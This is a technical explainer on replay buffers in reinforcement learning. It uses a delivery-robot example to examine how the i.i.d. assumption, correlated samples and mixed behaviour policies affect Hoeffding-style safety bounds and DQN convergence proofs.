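# Experience replay and the i.i.d. assumption in reinforcement learning safety guarantees

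## Replay buffers, independent samples and statistical safety claims

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many such systems store their past experience in a replay buffer and train on random draws from it. This practice dates from the early 1990s and spread widely after 2013, when researchers at DeepMind used it to train a neural network to play Atari games. A common justification is that random draws make the training data approximately independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), the condition under which many elementary statistical results hold. Numerical safety claims, such as that a robot collides on fewer than 2% of its trips, rely on the same results. Anyone using such a claim therefore needs to know whether the data met the condition and, if not, how much of the claim still holds.

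### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the entrance of an office building to a desk on the far side, and sometimes bumps into people or furniture. At each time step, say every second, the robot is in some *state* (its position, speed and sensor readings), takes an *action*, such as going forward or turning left, and receives a *reward*, a number the designers set in advance. Here the reward is −1 for every second of travel, −50 for a collision and +100 for delivering the parcel. The robot's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and may include some randomness.

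One recorded step is a *transition* (s, a, r, s′): a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. A complete trip is an episode, and the ordered sequence of its transitions is a *trajectory*. The *return* of a trip is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 1, a trip of 60 seconds with one collision has a return of 100 − 60 − 50 = −10.

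Many algorithms learn through the *action-value function*, or Q-function. It gives the return to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

Given the Q-function of the best possible policy, a robot can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning estimates that function. After a transition (s, a, r, s′), it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

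That maximum does not depend on what the robot did next. The robot may take a random turn one time in ten to explore, but the algorithm still learns about the policy that always takes the best-looking action. *Off-policy* learning means learning about one policy, the *target policy*, from data that another policy, the *behaviour policy*, collected. Replay depends on off-policy learning because most of the data in a buffer come from earlier versions of the policy.

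### The buffer and the reasons for it

Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) describe the usual design in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*. The buffer has a fixed size and holds the most recent transitions; once it is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest. At regular intervals the learning algorithm draws a batch, with every stored transition equally likely to be picked, and updates the network on it. For example, the robot takes a step and the system stores the transition. The algorithm then draws perhaps 32 transitions, one from this morning and the rest from various trips last week, computes the target for each, and adjusts the network's weights to move the 32 estimates closer to their targets. The robot takes its next step under a very slightly different policy. Prioritised schemes replay some transitions more often than others, but uniform sampling remains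 in wide use, as *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes.

The name "experience replay" goes back to Lin's (1992) *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin's agents collected food in a simulated 25-by-25 grid while four enemies chased them. Ordinary Q-learning uses each experience once and throws it away, which Lin considered wasteful because some experiences are rare and obtaining others harms the agent. An agent that learns faster also takes less damage while it learns.

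This argument does not rely on independence, and Lin replayed whole episodes rather than single transitions drawn at random. After each game the agent replayed between 4 and 12 of the latest 100 episodes, strongly favoring recent ones. It replayed each episode backwards so that credit or blame for the ending reached the earlier steps sooner. Agents with replay learned significantly faster than those without, though in the first of Lin's two studies the two groups' performance did not differ significantly after 300 training games.

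Lin was also wary of replay. Replaying old experience amounts to sampling old policies, so the agents skipped recorded actions that their current policy would rarely choose (for most of the Q-learning agents' data, those with a probability below 1%). Replaying an experience also doesn't provide a new sample of an action's outcomes. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. An agent that avoids the penalty once and then trains on that experience many times will come to treat the action as harmless.

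The argument from correlation became prominent two decades later. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-function, on seven Atari games from screen images alone. They noted that most deep learning algorithms assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. Game data violates both assumptions, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the mix of situations shifts as the player improves. Their buffer held the one million most recent frames, and the algorithm drew batches of 32 from it.

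Mnih and colleagues still listed reuse as one of the benefits. With a batch of 32 at every step, the algorithm draws each transition 32 times on average before the buffer discards it. The batches were also more informative. The delivery robot would learn little more from 32 consecutive seconds in one corridor than from a single one of them, whereas averaging over 32 seconds from different days makes the update less noisy. Mnih and colleagues were also worried about feedback. When the network currently sends the robot down the east corridor, all new data come from there. A network that trains only on new data may get stuck there or swing back and forth, whereas a buffer still contains trips through the west corridor.

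The replay buffer in the 2015 version of DQN also held up to one million transitions, and later systems often kept that number. DQN made one update for every four steps, so Fedus and colleagues calculate that the oldest transition in a full buffer came from a policy 250,000 updates old.

Since then, explanations of replay have shifted from correlation to the stronger notion of i.i.d. data. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduces replay as a remedy for correlated updates that break the i.i.d. assumption, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that random sampling makes training samples "approximately i.i.d." *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, stays closer to the original wording and says that replay breaks temporal correlations. The approximation may be harmless when explaining why training became more stable, since an update only has to move the network in roughly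 the right direction. But a statement that gives a probability must account for the size of the approximation error in that probability.

### Two conditions in one abbreviation

Samples are independent when no sample carries information about another, and identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution. Either property can hold without the other.

Suppose a robot's log lists 10,000 trips, each marked 1 for a collision or 0 for none. If the robot made only 100 trips and a software fault copied each of them into the log 100 times, each entry still has the right distribution, but the copies are not independent, and the log contains no more information than the original 100 trips. Suppose instead that the robot made 10,000 separate trips, half with an old policy that collides on 10% of trips and half with a new one that collides on 2%. Those entries are independent but not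 identically distributed, and their average of about 6% matches neither policy's collision rate. A replay buffer can violate both independence and identical distribution, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and the policy keeps changing.

### What independence buys

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general formula for sums. For the mean X̄ of n independent values between 0 and 1 it becomes

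$$P\left(\mathbb{E}[\bar X] - \bar X \ge \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To get a usable margin, set the right-hand side equal to the risk of error one is willing to accept, δ, and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For n = 10,000 and 95% one-sided confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 is about 3.00, so the margin is the square root of 3.00/20,000, or about 0.012. If the robot collided on 70 of 10,000 independent trips, a rate of 0.7%, we can say with 95% confidence that its true collision rate is below 2%. Halving the margin requires four times as many trips.

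The inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. After 10,000 trips without a collision, its upper bound on the collision rate is 1.2%, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives about 0.03%. Its advantage is that it assumes little about the values beyond their range and independence.

The exponent contains n because the proof assumes that the samples are independent. This assumption lets the proof factor the expected value of an exponential of the sum into a product of n expected values, one for each sample, a step that is not valid in general for dependent variables. In the log with the copied trips, the correct n is 100, and the margin is 0.12. An analyst who entered 10,000 would report a margin ten times too narrow and could not detect the mistake from the arithmetic alone.

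Identical distribution, by contrast, matters when interpreting the result, but the inequality does not require it. For the log with two policies, the bound is valid but applies to the average of the two collision rates. If the change of policy had instead raised the robot's collision rate from 2% to 10%, the log would again average about 6% and the upper bound would be roughly 7%, but the policy now running in the building would have a collision rate above that bound.

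### The parts of a safety claim

A *safety claim* is a statement that, with a stated probability, a policy's return is above a floor or its rate of harm is below a ceiling. A claim about harm has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm rate of policy π is at most c, provided the data satisfy certain assumptions." The computed number c is a *certificate*.

Lin tested the best agent on 8,000 randomly generated environments. It got all the food in 39.9% of them, was killed by enemies in 31.9%, and ran out of energy in 28.2%. Lin did not compute a bound, but Hoeffding's inequality with n = 8,000 gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and therefore an upper bound of 33.3% on the rate at which enemies kill the agent.

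The 33.3% figure in this claim covers only deaths caused by enemies. An agent in the game also dies when it runs out of energy, and a ceiling on deaths from all causes would be 61.5%. Quoting 33.3% as the agent's death rate would confuse these two quantities.

The *policy* is the trained network with its weights frozen. If the agent had kept learning during the test, the 8,000 results would have come from a long series of policies, and the ceiling would have applied to their average.

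The 5% *failure probability* describes how often the procedure gives a ceiling that is too low, not how often the agent dies, though the two are easily confused. If many laboratories each ran such a test and computed such a ceiling, on average at most one in twenty would publish a ceiling below the true rate.

The certificate is valid only if the 8,000 environments are independent draws from the same generator that will produce the environments the agent meets later. If those later environments have faster enemies or a larger grid, the certificate no longer applies, however large the test was.

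### Claims about training and claims about a policy

Theorems about reinforcement learning often concern whether training works rather than safety. They bound the distance between the learned Q-function and the optimal one, or show that this distance shrinks to zero as data accumulate. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) proves a result of this kind for deep Q-learning without requiring independent samples.

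Such a theorem can hold for a robot that is too dangerous to deploy. Under the rewards above, suppose that a crowded corridor saves 20 seconds and carries a 10% risk of a collision. The collision risk lowers the expected reward by 5 points and the time saved raises it by 20, so the optimal policy takes the corridor. Training that converges perfectly then produces a robot that collides on one trip in ten. An engineer can also bound a policy's collision rate without any proof about its training, by freezing the policy and running fresh, independent test trips. The bound holds however the policy was produced, as long as the test trips played no part in producing or choosing it.

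Claims about training also depend on assumptions about data, and the replay buffer directly affects whether those assumptions hold. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) is unusually explicit about its assumptions. It analyses a method that improves its Q-function through a series of regressions. The main guarantee allows the policy that collects the data to depend on everything that happened before, but the method may use each transition in only one regression, in the round when the system collected it. A separate result covers a single i.i.d. data set that the algorithm reuses in every round. Neither result covers general replay, in which later regressions reuse stored transitions, and the paper names the deep reinforcement learning algorithms SAC and TD3 among the cases it does not cover.

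## What random sampling from a buffer does and does not make independent

Suppose the delivery robot's buffer holds 10,000 transitions. The learning algorithm draws 32 of them, each time picking any of the 10,000 with equal probability and leaving it in the buffer. Given the buffer's contents, these 32 draws are exactly i.i.d. Every draw has the same distribution, and knowing one draw reveals nothing about the next. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the empirical buffer distribution. For a buffer D with stored transitions x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

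$$\hat\mu_D(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\{x = x_j\}$$

which is simply the share of stored transitions that equal x. Many programs draw each batch without replacement, so that no entry appears twice in it. The difference is tiny for large buffers: with a million transitions, only about one batch of 32 in 2,000 would contain a repeat anyway.

However, a safety claim is about how the robot behaves in the building under one policy, and the draws are not i.i.d. samples of that behaviour. An analyst could draw a million i.i.d. entries from the log with 100 trips copied 100 times and still know about only 100 trips. Bista describes replay as a way to decorrelate and reuse data, "not as a perfect IID generator".

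### Four ways the contents differ from fresh samples

Stored transitions are correlated in time. If a corridor is crowded at one second, it is probably still crowded at the next. If the buffer covers only a quiet afternoon, every batch comes from that afternoon, regardless of the order in which the algorithm draws the transitions.

The transitions also come from different behaviour policies. Even if an engineer fixed the sequence of policies in advance and made every trip independent, the buffer would still describe a mixture of those policies. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), which studies a method that combines planning with a learned value function, likewise notes that the data in its buffer do not directly correspond to the current policy.

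In practice, the algorithm chooses later policies based on earlier data. Suppose a robot tries a corridor with a 10% risk of collision. If it collides, the algorithm never sends it there again. Otherwise, the algorithm sends it through once more. One time in ten, the log ends with a collision rate of 100%. In the remaining cases, it ends with 0% or 50%, with an expected value of 5%. The expected recorded rate is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%, although each trip carried a risk of 10%. The recorded rate is too high on average because the algorithm stops collecting data after an early collision, and random sampling from the log can't supply the missing trips. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization*, treat this dependence between policies separately from the dependence between successive states.

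Finally, the algorithm reuses data that it has already used to fit the network or the policy. Suppose that ten routes through the building each carry a 5% risk of collision and the buffer holds 20 independent trips on each. The chance that a given route has no recorded collisions is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is nearly 99%. A policy that takes the route with the fewest recorded collisions will therefore almost always have a recorded rate of zero, although its true rate is 5%. The error arises because the same trips are used both to choose the route and to estimate its risk, and it occurs even though the trips are independent and one fixed policy could have collected them all.

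This kind of selection matters in safe reinforcement learning, where an algorithm maximises return while trying to keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that methods that adjust a penalty on cost as they learn significantly underestimated the cost when they used off-policy data, and therefore broke the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) attributes such underestimates to the objective itself, because an algorithm that searches for high estimated return and low estimated cost tends to find actions whose cost it has underestimated.

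Reuse can also make the training error misleading. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) compared a Q-network's error on transitions from the replay buffer with its error on held-out transitions from the same distribution. On a simulated humanoid crawling task, larger batches generally lowered the training error, but in the smaller networks, 256 and 512 units wide, the held-out error levelled off or rose. Larger networks could use larger batches without this problem. Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to poor targets rather than memorised transitions. A small network cannot change its estimate for one transition without disturbing its estimates for others, which are used to compute the next targets.

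The amount of reuse is a design choice. With batches of 32, an algorithm draws each transition eight times on average if it updates every four steps, and four times if it updates every eight. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the lower rate. Doubling that rate reduced the performance of both versions of its algorithm. The paper attributes this to potential overfitting and to faster change in the policies represented in the buffer. The result is not a general rule, because the older Double DQN did not benefit from the lower rate.

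### What the policy cannot change

The mixture of policies does not affect the distribution of the next state given state s and action a. That distribution depends on the building and the robot's mechanics, not on the policy that chose a. Suppose that going forward at a certain doorway brings the robot face to face with a person 5% of the time. A cautious policy goes forward on 10% of visits and a bold policy on 90%. The bold policy produces more records of going forward, but under either policy, a person appears in 5% of those records on average.

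To write this down, suppose that the sequence of policies was fixed in advance. Let dₙ(s) be the probability that the robot was in state s when it recorded the n-th of N transitions, and let μₙ be the behaviour policy at that moment. The probability that a uniform draw yields s, a and s′ is then

$$p(s,a,s') = d(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a), \qquad d(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n(s)\,\mu_n(a\mid s)$$

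The policies affect only d, the coverage of states and actions. For any fixed Q-function, the average one-step target is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \mid s,a\right] = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where r(s, a) is the expected reward. No behaviour policy appears on the right-hand side, so the target is unbiased under any mixture of policies. This is why Q-learning can use old data at all. *Greedy-Step Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly lists the one-step update as needing neither a correction for off-policy data nor any knowledge of the behaviour policy.

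Even when the policies respond to earlier data, each new transition follows P(s′ | s, a), given everything recorded before it. But an average over the finished log can be biased, as in the corridor example with one or two trips. The Q-function must also be fixed independently of the transitions. If the algorithm has already fitted Q to them, their chance outcomes have influenced the estimates used in the target.

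The argument applies only to one-step targets. A two-step target also includes the reward from the robot's next action, which an old policy chose. If that policy usually turned from the doorway into a crowded corridor, its collisions there lower the target for going forward, even though the current policy would turn the other way. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the multi-step version of Q-learning does not correct for this mismatch.

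The state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. In Atari games, a single image shows a ball's position but not its direction, so DQN receives the last four images together. If the delivery robot's records left out its speed, going forward near a person would end in a collision more often in data from a fast policy than in data from a slow one. The environment must also stay the same. Bista gives the example of several drones learning at the same time. When the other drones change their policies, one drone's stored transitions become out of date.

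Even when the targets are unbiased, buffers with different data distributions can produce different trained networks. Training minimises an average error that weights each state-action pair in proportion to d(s, a). If 90% of the data come from the west corridor, a network of limited capacity will fit the west corridor at the expense of the east one. If no policy ever entered the east corridor, the buffer contains no data about it.

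Uniform sampling preserves the recorded frequencies of outcomes for each state and action. Prioritised replay distorts them because it draws transitions with large errors more often. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) tests this in a game with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The risky action gives 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 1.

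Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 tries of the risky action, 10 of them with the big payout, and the network correctly estimates the action's value as 1. The error is 99 for a payout and 1 for a blank. Under their setting, the sampling probability is proportional to the error raised to the power 0.6, so the algorithm draws a given payout about 16 times as often as a given blank. Payouts make up 14% of the replayed tries instead of 1%, and the average target is about 14. Without a correction, the risky action would look far better than the safe one.

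Prioritised replay usually includes importance weights that reduce this distortion, but they often correct it only partly until late in training. In the experiment, every method eventually chose the safe action, but the return averaged over training was 1.59 with prioritised replay and 1.97 with uniform replay. In a slippery grid world with large penalties for falling into holes, the success rate near the end of training was 62% with prioritised replay and 86% with uniform replay. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof then used priorities only to select a state and action, and drew uniformly from the outcomes recorded for that pair, which raised the success rate to 87%.

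Their remedy restores the frequencies in the buffer, which match those in the environment only if the buffer is representative. Another approach is to restart the simulator from stored states. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) notes that this makes it possible to favor some states over others without distorting outcomes, because the environment generates a new transition each time.

### How correlated are two random batches?

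*Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers* (Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro, 2022) works out how much correlation remains after random sampling. It treats the stored data as a random process in which each new item enters a buffer of size N and pushes out the oldest. A function turns the item from time t into a number Z(t). For the robot, Z(t) could be 1 if a person is within a metre of it at second t, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm draws K items at random and averages their numbers, then does the same with another batch τ steps later. The remaining correlation is how strongly these two averages vary together.

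Pick one item from each batch. Each is equally likely to sit at any of the N positions in the buffer at the time of its draw, which gives N² equally likely pairs of positions. In N − |d| of these pairs the positions differ by d, so the items lie τ + d steps apart in time. If C_Z(k) is the covariance of two values k steps apart in the original process, the covariance of the two batch averages is

$$C_Y(\tau) = \sum_{|d|<N} w_d\,C_Z(\tau+d), \qquad w_d = \frac{N-|d|}{N^2}$$

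This is a weighted average of the original covariances. For a buffer of three items, the weights are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. For any N, the weights form a triangle and sum to 1. The batch size K does not appear because the same argument applies to every pair of items.

Di Castro Shashua and colleagues describe the effect as a reduction of the covariance by a factor of N. That is accurate at τ = 0 if the original values were already independent, but in general the reduction depends on how fast the correlation fades. If the covariance were the same at every distance, the weighted average would equal it and the buffer would not reduce it at all.

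For a numerical example, suppose that from one second to the next the robot's situation stays the same with probability 0.9. Otherwise a new situation arises at random, with the same probabilities each time. Values k seconds apart then have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.35 after ten seconds and about 0.002 after a minute. Let the buffer hold N = 10,000 seconds, and scale the values so that each has a variance of 1. For two batches that the algorithm draws separately from the same buffer, τ is 0. Nearly all of the covariance comes from small d, where the weights are close to 1/N, so

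$$C_Y(0) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.9^k\right) = \frac{1+18}{10{,}000} = 0.0019$$

Random sampling is a large improvement for training. Two random draws have a correlation of 0.0019, compared with 0.9 for values from neighbouring seconds. The average of 32 consecutive values has a variance of 0.42, so it is about as precise as an average of two or three independent values. The average of 32 random draws has a variance of 0.033, so it is about as precise as an average of 30 independent values.

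But 0.0019 is also the variance of the average over the whole buffer. An average of n independent values has a variance of 1/n, so the average of the 10,000 stored values is only as precise as an average of about 1/0.0019, or 526, independent values, which is the effective sample size. Replacing 10,000 with 526 in Hoeffding's inequality widens the margin from 0.012 to roughly 0.053 at the same 95% confidence. If the robot was within a metre of a person in 0.7% of the recorded seconds, the upper bound on the long-run share rises from 1.9% to 6.0%.

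Drawing more batches cannot narrow this margin. For M batches of 32 draws each, the variance of the overall average is approximately

$$0.0019 + \frac{0.998}{32M}$$

The second term is the noise from sampling the buffer, and it shrinks as M grows, so the total falls from 0.033 with one batch to 0.0022 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.0019, because the first term, the buffer's own deviation from the long-run average, does not depend on M. An analyst who drew a million values and treated them as independent evidence about the robot would calculate a margin of 0.0012, which is more than forty times too narrow.

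Comparing batches does not reveal the mistake either, because they all share the buffer's deviation. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues estimate the variance of their updates with a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive observations rather than single ones and so keeps most of the dependence. In the robot example, resampling single seconds would give an estimated variance of about 0.0001 for the buffer average, while resampling blocks of 100 seconds would give about 0.0017, much closer to the true 0.0019.

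New data reduce the dependence between batches. After 5,000 more seconds, the robot has replaced half of the buffer, and the covariance between a batch drawn then and one drawn at the start is about 0.00095. After 10,000 seconds, the covariance is practically zero. Running several copies of the environment in parallel, which *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes as a common response to correlation, makes each batch more varied. But eight independent robots that record for 1,250 seconds each give an effective sample size of about 530, hardly more than one robot gives in 10,000 seconds.

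### When the wider margin is a proved bound

Substituting an effective sample size into Hoeffding's inequality is only a rule of thumb in general, since the inequality assumes independence. For this example a theorem confirms the result. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) extends the inequality to Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a shorter proof. For values between 0 and 1 with long-run mean m and average Z̄, a lower-tail version of the bound is

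$$P\left(m - \bar Z \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,2n\varepsilon^2\right)$$

Here λ is the largest possible correlation between any quantity computed from one state and any quantity computed from the next. For independent data, λ is 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary inequality. In the robot example, λ is 0.9, so the extra factor is 1/19, and the margin is again 0.053. Kachaiev also explains that no larger factor would be valid for all chains with the same λ.

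This bound requires an upper limit on λ, and the logged quantity alone may not be enough to determine one. For example, encounters with people might last only seconds while the crowding of the whole building changes over hours. With λ = 0.99, the effective sample size would fall to about 50 and the margin would rise to 0.17.

The formula also assumes that the process starts in its long-run distribution. If the robot always starts at the entrance, where it spends 5% of its time in the long run, a version of the bound still holds with the right-hand side multiplied by 20. The margin for λ = 0.9 then grows from 0.053 to 0.075. Proofs about training account for dependence in a related way, usually through the mixing time.

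All these numbers depend on the process being stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. That assumption is reasonable for a robot with a frozen policy in an unchanging building, but a learning robot keeps changing its policy. Di Castro Shashua and colleagues remark that stationarity is not typically a desired property in reinforcement learning. In their analysis of a learning algorithm, the expected update is an average over the policies that filled the buffer. The average reduces to a single policy only because they hold the policy fixed in that part of the proof.

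### A buffer filled by two policies

To isolate the effect of changing policies, suppose that the buffer now records 10,000 independent trips. A cautious policy made 9,000 of them and collides on 0.1% of its trips. The current, faster policy made the other 1,000 and collides on 5%. The expected collision rate in the buffer is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

or 59 collisions, 50 of them from the current policy. With the margin of 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 independent trips, the upper bound is 1.8%. As with the earlier log of two policies, this bound covers only their average. An analyst who took it to describe the current policy would report a collision rate below 2% for a robot that collides on one trip in twenty.

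Drawing a million samples from this mixed buffer would only bring the average closer to 0.59%, which is the wrong value. Neither a larger sample nor an effective sample size calculation shows how far off it is. A wider margin can account for correlation in time, because in that case the average is still centred on the right value.

If the log records which policy made each trip, the analyst can use only the 1,000 trips of the current policy. With 50 collisions among them, the rate is 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound is 8.9%. This guarantee is much weaker than 1.8%, but it applies to the current policy. The bound is valid if the policy stayed fixed for those trips and nobody used them to train or select it. Importance weights let the analyst use the older trips as well, but they add variance.

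During training, the policy may change after every few steps, so no single version has 1,000 trips. The remaining option is a window of recent data. If the window covers the last 2,000 trips, half of them from the cautious policy, the expected rate is 2.55%. A window of 100 trips contains only current data but has a margin of 12 percentage points. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the same trade-off for its own learning method, where a short window reduces the shift between policies but raises the variance, and a long one can bias the estimate towards older policies.

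Li and colleagues use such a window to control exploration. Their algorithm keeps a separate buffer of recent data and compares the average cost in it with the permitted limit. When the average exceeds the limit, the algorithm reduces how far the robot's exploratory actions may depart from its learned policy. A slightly outdated average is adequate here, since the algorithm keeps correcting it as new data arrive. Using the average to certify the current policy would also require a bound on how much the cost can have changed between the oldest policy in the window and the newest.

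## Proofs that assume independent draws and proofs that allow correlation

Many proofs about deep Q-learning treat replayed transitions as independent samples from one distribution. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a well-known example, turns each stage of DQN's training into a regression problem. It uses DQN's *target network*, a second copy of the Q-network used only to compute targets. The algorithm keeps this copy fixed for a set number of steps and then overwrites it with the current weights, so the targets don't change between overwrites as the network learns.

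For a fixed Q-function Q, let TQ(s, a) be the average one-step target for state s and action a. The target computed from a single transition is then

$$Y = (TQ)(s,a) + \xi$$

where the noise ξ comes from the random reward and next state and averages zero. If the robot goes forward at a doorway where a person appears 5% of the time, most recorded targets lie a little above TQ and a few lie far below it. Training has to recover the function TQ from such noisy values, which is ordinary regression.

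Fan and colleagues then replace the buffer with i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution σ over states and actions. In each of K rounds, the algorithm draws n new transitions, computes their targets with the latest Q-function and picks the network with the smallest average squared error. Real DQN takes many small gradient steps between two overwrites of the target network and may never find the best network. The n in the theorem is therefore closer to the amount of data used across all those steps than to a batch of 32.

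### Where independence enters

The proof first shows how errors in single rounds add up. Let π_K be the policy that always takes the best-looking action after K rounds, Q* the optimal Q-function and R_max the largest possible reward in absolute value. Then

$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_K}\|_{1,\mu} \le \frac{2\gamma\,\phi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_k \|Q_k - TQ_{k-1}\|_{\sigma} + \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max}$$

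The left-hand side is the average shortfall of the learned policy over a chosen distribution μ of states and actions. The first term on the right depends on the worst regression error in any round, and the second shrinks as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the second term falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds.

The number φ measures how well σ covers the places that any sequence of policies could reach. Suppose 1% of the draws come from the east corridor and some policy would spend all its time there, distributed within the corridor as in the data. The corresponding coefficient is 10, or infinite if σ leaves the corridor out. Even with perfect coverage, φ is at least 1, so with γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies the regression error by about 20,000.

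None of this depends on independence. It matters in the second part of the proof, which bounds the regression error in one round:

$$\|Q_{k+1}-TQ_k\|_{\sigma}^2 \le 4a^2 + C\,V_{\max}^2\,\frac{\log N}{n}$$

Here a is the error that would remain even for the best network, V_max is the largest possible value, and C is an unspecified constant. The second term accounts for networks that fit the n draws well by luck. To bound it, a proof of this kind approximates the infinitely many possible networks by a finite list of N. It bounds the probability that the sample is misleading about each one, then adds up the N probabilities. For independent draws, each probability falls exponentially with n, so the second term grows only with the logarithm of N.

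The draws must also be independent between rounds, because the targets are unbiased only if Q_k was not fitted to the same transitions. Fan and colleagues ensure this by drawing a new sample in every round.

A larger network has a smaller a but a larger log N. With the best compromise, the error falls in proportion to

$$n^{-s/(2s+d)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here s is the smoothness of the target function, roughly the number of well-behaved derivatives it has, and d is the number of dimensions in which it really varies. For the standard class of smooth functions, Fan and colleagues note that no method can achieve a better exponent.

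### How good the approximation can be

Fan and colleagues justify the i.i.d. draws by noting that DQN's buffer is very large and that its policy explores. They argue that drawing from the buffer is therefore close to drawing independent transitions from an exploratory policy. We can check this for a robot with a fixed policy using the earlier example, in which the situation stays the same from one second to the next with probability 0.9. In a buffer of a million seconds, two random draws have a correlation of about 0.000019, so an average over 10,000 draws is about as precise as one over 8,400 independent values. If the situation persists with probability 0.99 instead, the average is about as precise as one over 3,300 independent values.

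So the assumption can be quite accurate for a single regression if n is much smaller than the buffer's effective sample size. That size is about 53,000 when the probability is 0.9, so the theorem would be far too optimistic if we set n to a million.

Independence between rounds is harder to defend. In a simulated moon landing experiment described below, the buffer holds a million transitions and the algorithm overwrites the target network every 1,000 steps. Once the buffer is full, two consecutive rounds share 99.9% of their stored data. A larger buffer makes the draws within a round less correlated but increases this overlap.

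Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make a stronger assumption in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*. They study DQN with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Their motivation is partly that applications requiring reliable and safe decisions need theory. Under their assumptions, the Q-function converges geometrically to the optimal one, up to an estimation error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples.

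Their Assumption 2 is that each batch consists of i.i.d. draws from the stationary distribution of the current behaviour policy, the long-run distribution of states and actions under that policy. They too point to buffers with millions of transitions. A large buffer supports the claim of independence, but it makes the data less likely to come from the current policy. A smaller buffer would hold more recent data, but its transitions would be more strongly correlated.

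Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm in which each outer loop has its own buffer, filled by that loop's policy. Ordinary DQN also keeps data from earlier policies. Keeping this data need not bias the one-step targets, and it is less of a problem for Fan and colleagues, whose σ can be any distribution with good enough coverage, including one produced by a mixture of policies fixed in advance. But Zhang and colleagues' error bound includes the fraction of actions in the current data on which the current greedy policy differs from the optimal one. If most of the buffer comes from older policies, a fraction calculated for the current policy no longer describes the training data.

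*Limiting-Kernel Q(λ)* (Ok, Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues, 2026) proves that its algorithm converges to the optimal values in finite problems, but the proof still requires a fixed behaviour policy and i.i.d. starting state-action pairs.

### Replacing real blocks with independent ones

One way to drop the i.i.d. assumption is to leave gaps in the data. Agarwal, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Online Target Q-Learning with Reverse Experience Replay*, do this for Q-functions that are tables or linear functions of known features. Their data come from a single trajectory under one fixed behaviour policy. The algorithm, Q-Rex, cuts the trajectory into blocks, trains on each block from its last step to its first, and skips some data between blocks. The gap must be several mixing times long, and longer if there are many blocks or the permitted failure probability is small. In their setting each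 block is ten times as long as a gap, so the algorithm discards about 9% of the data.

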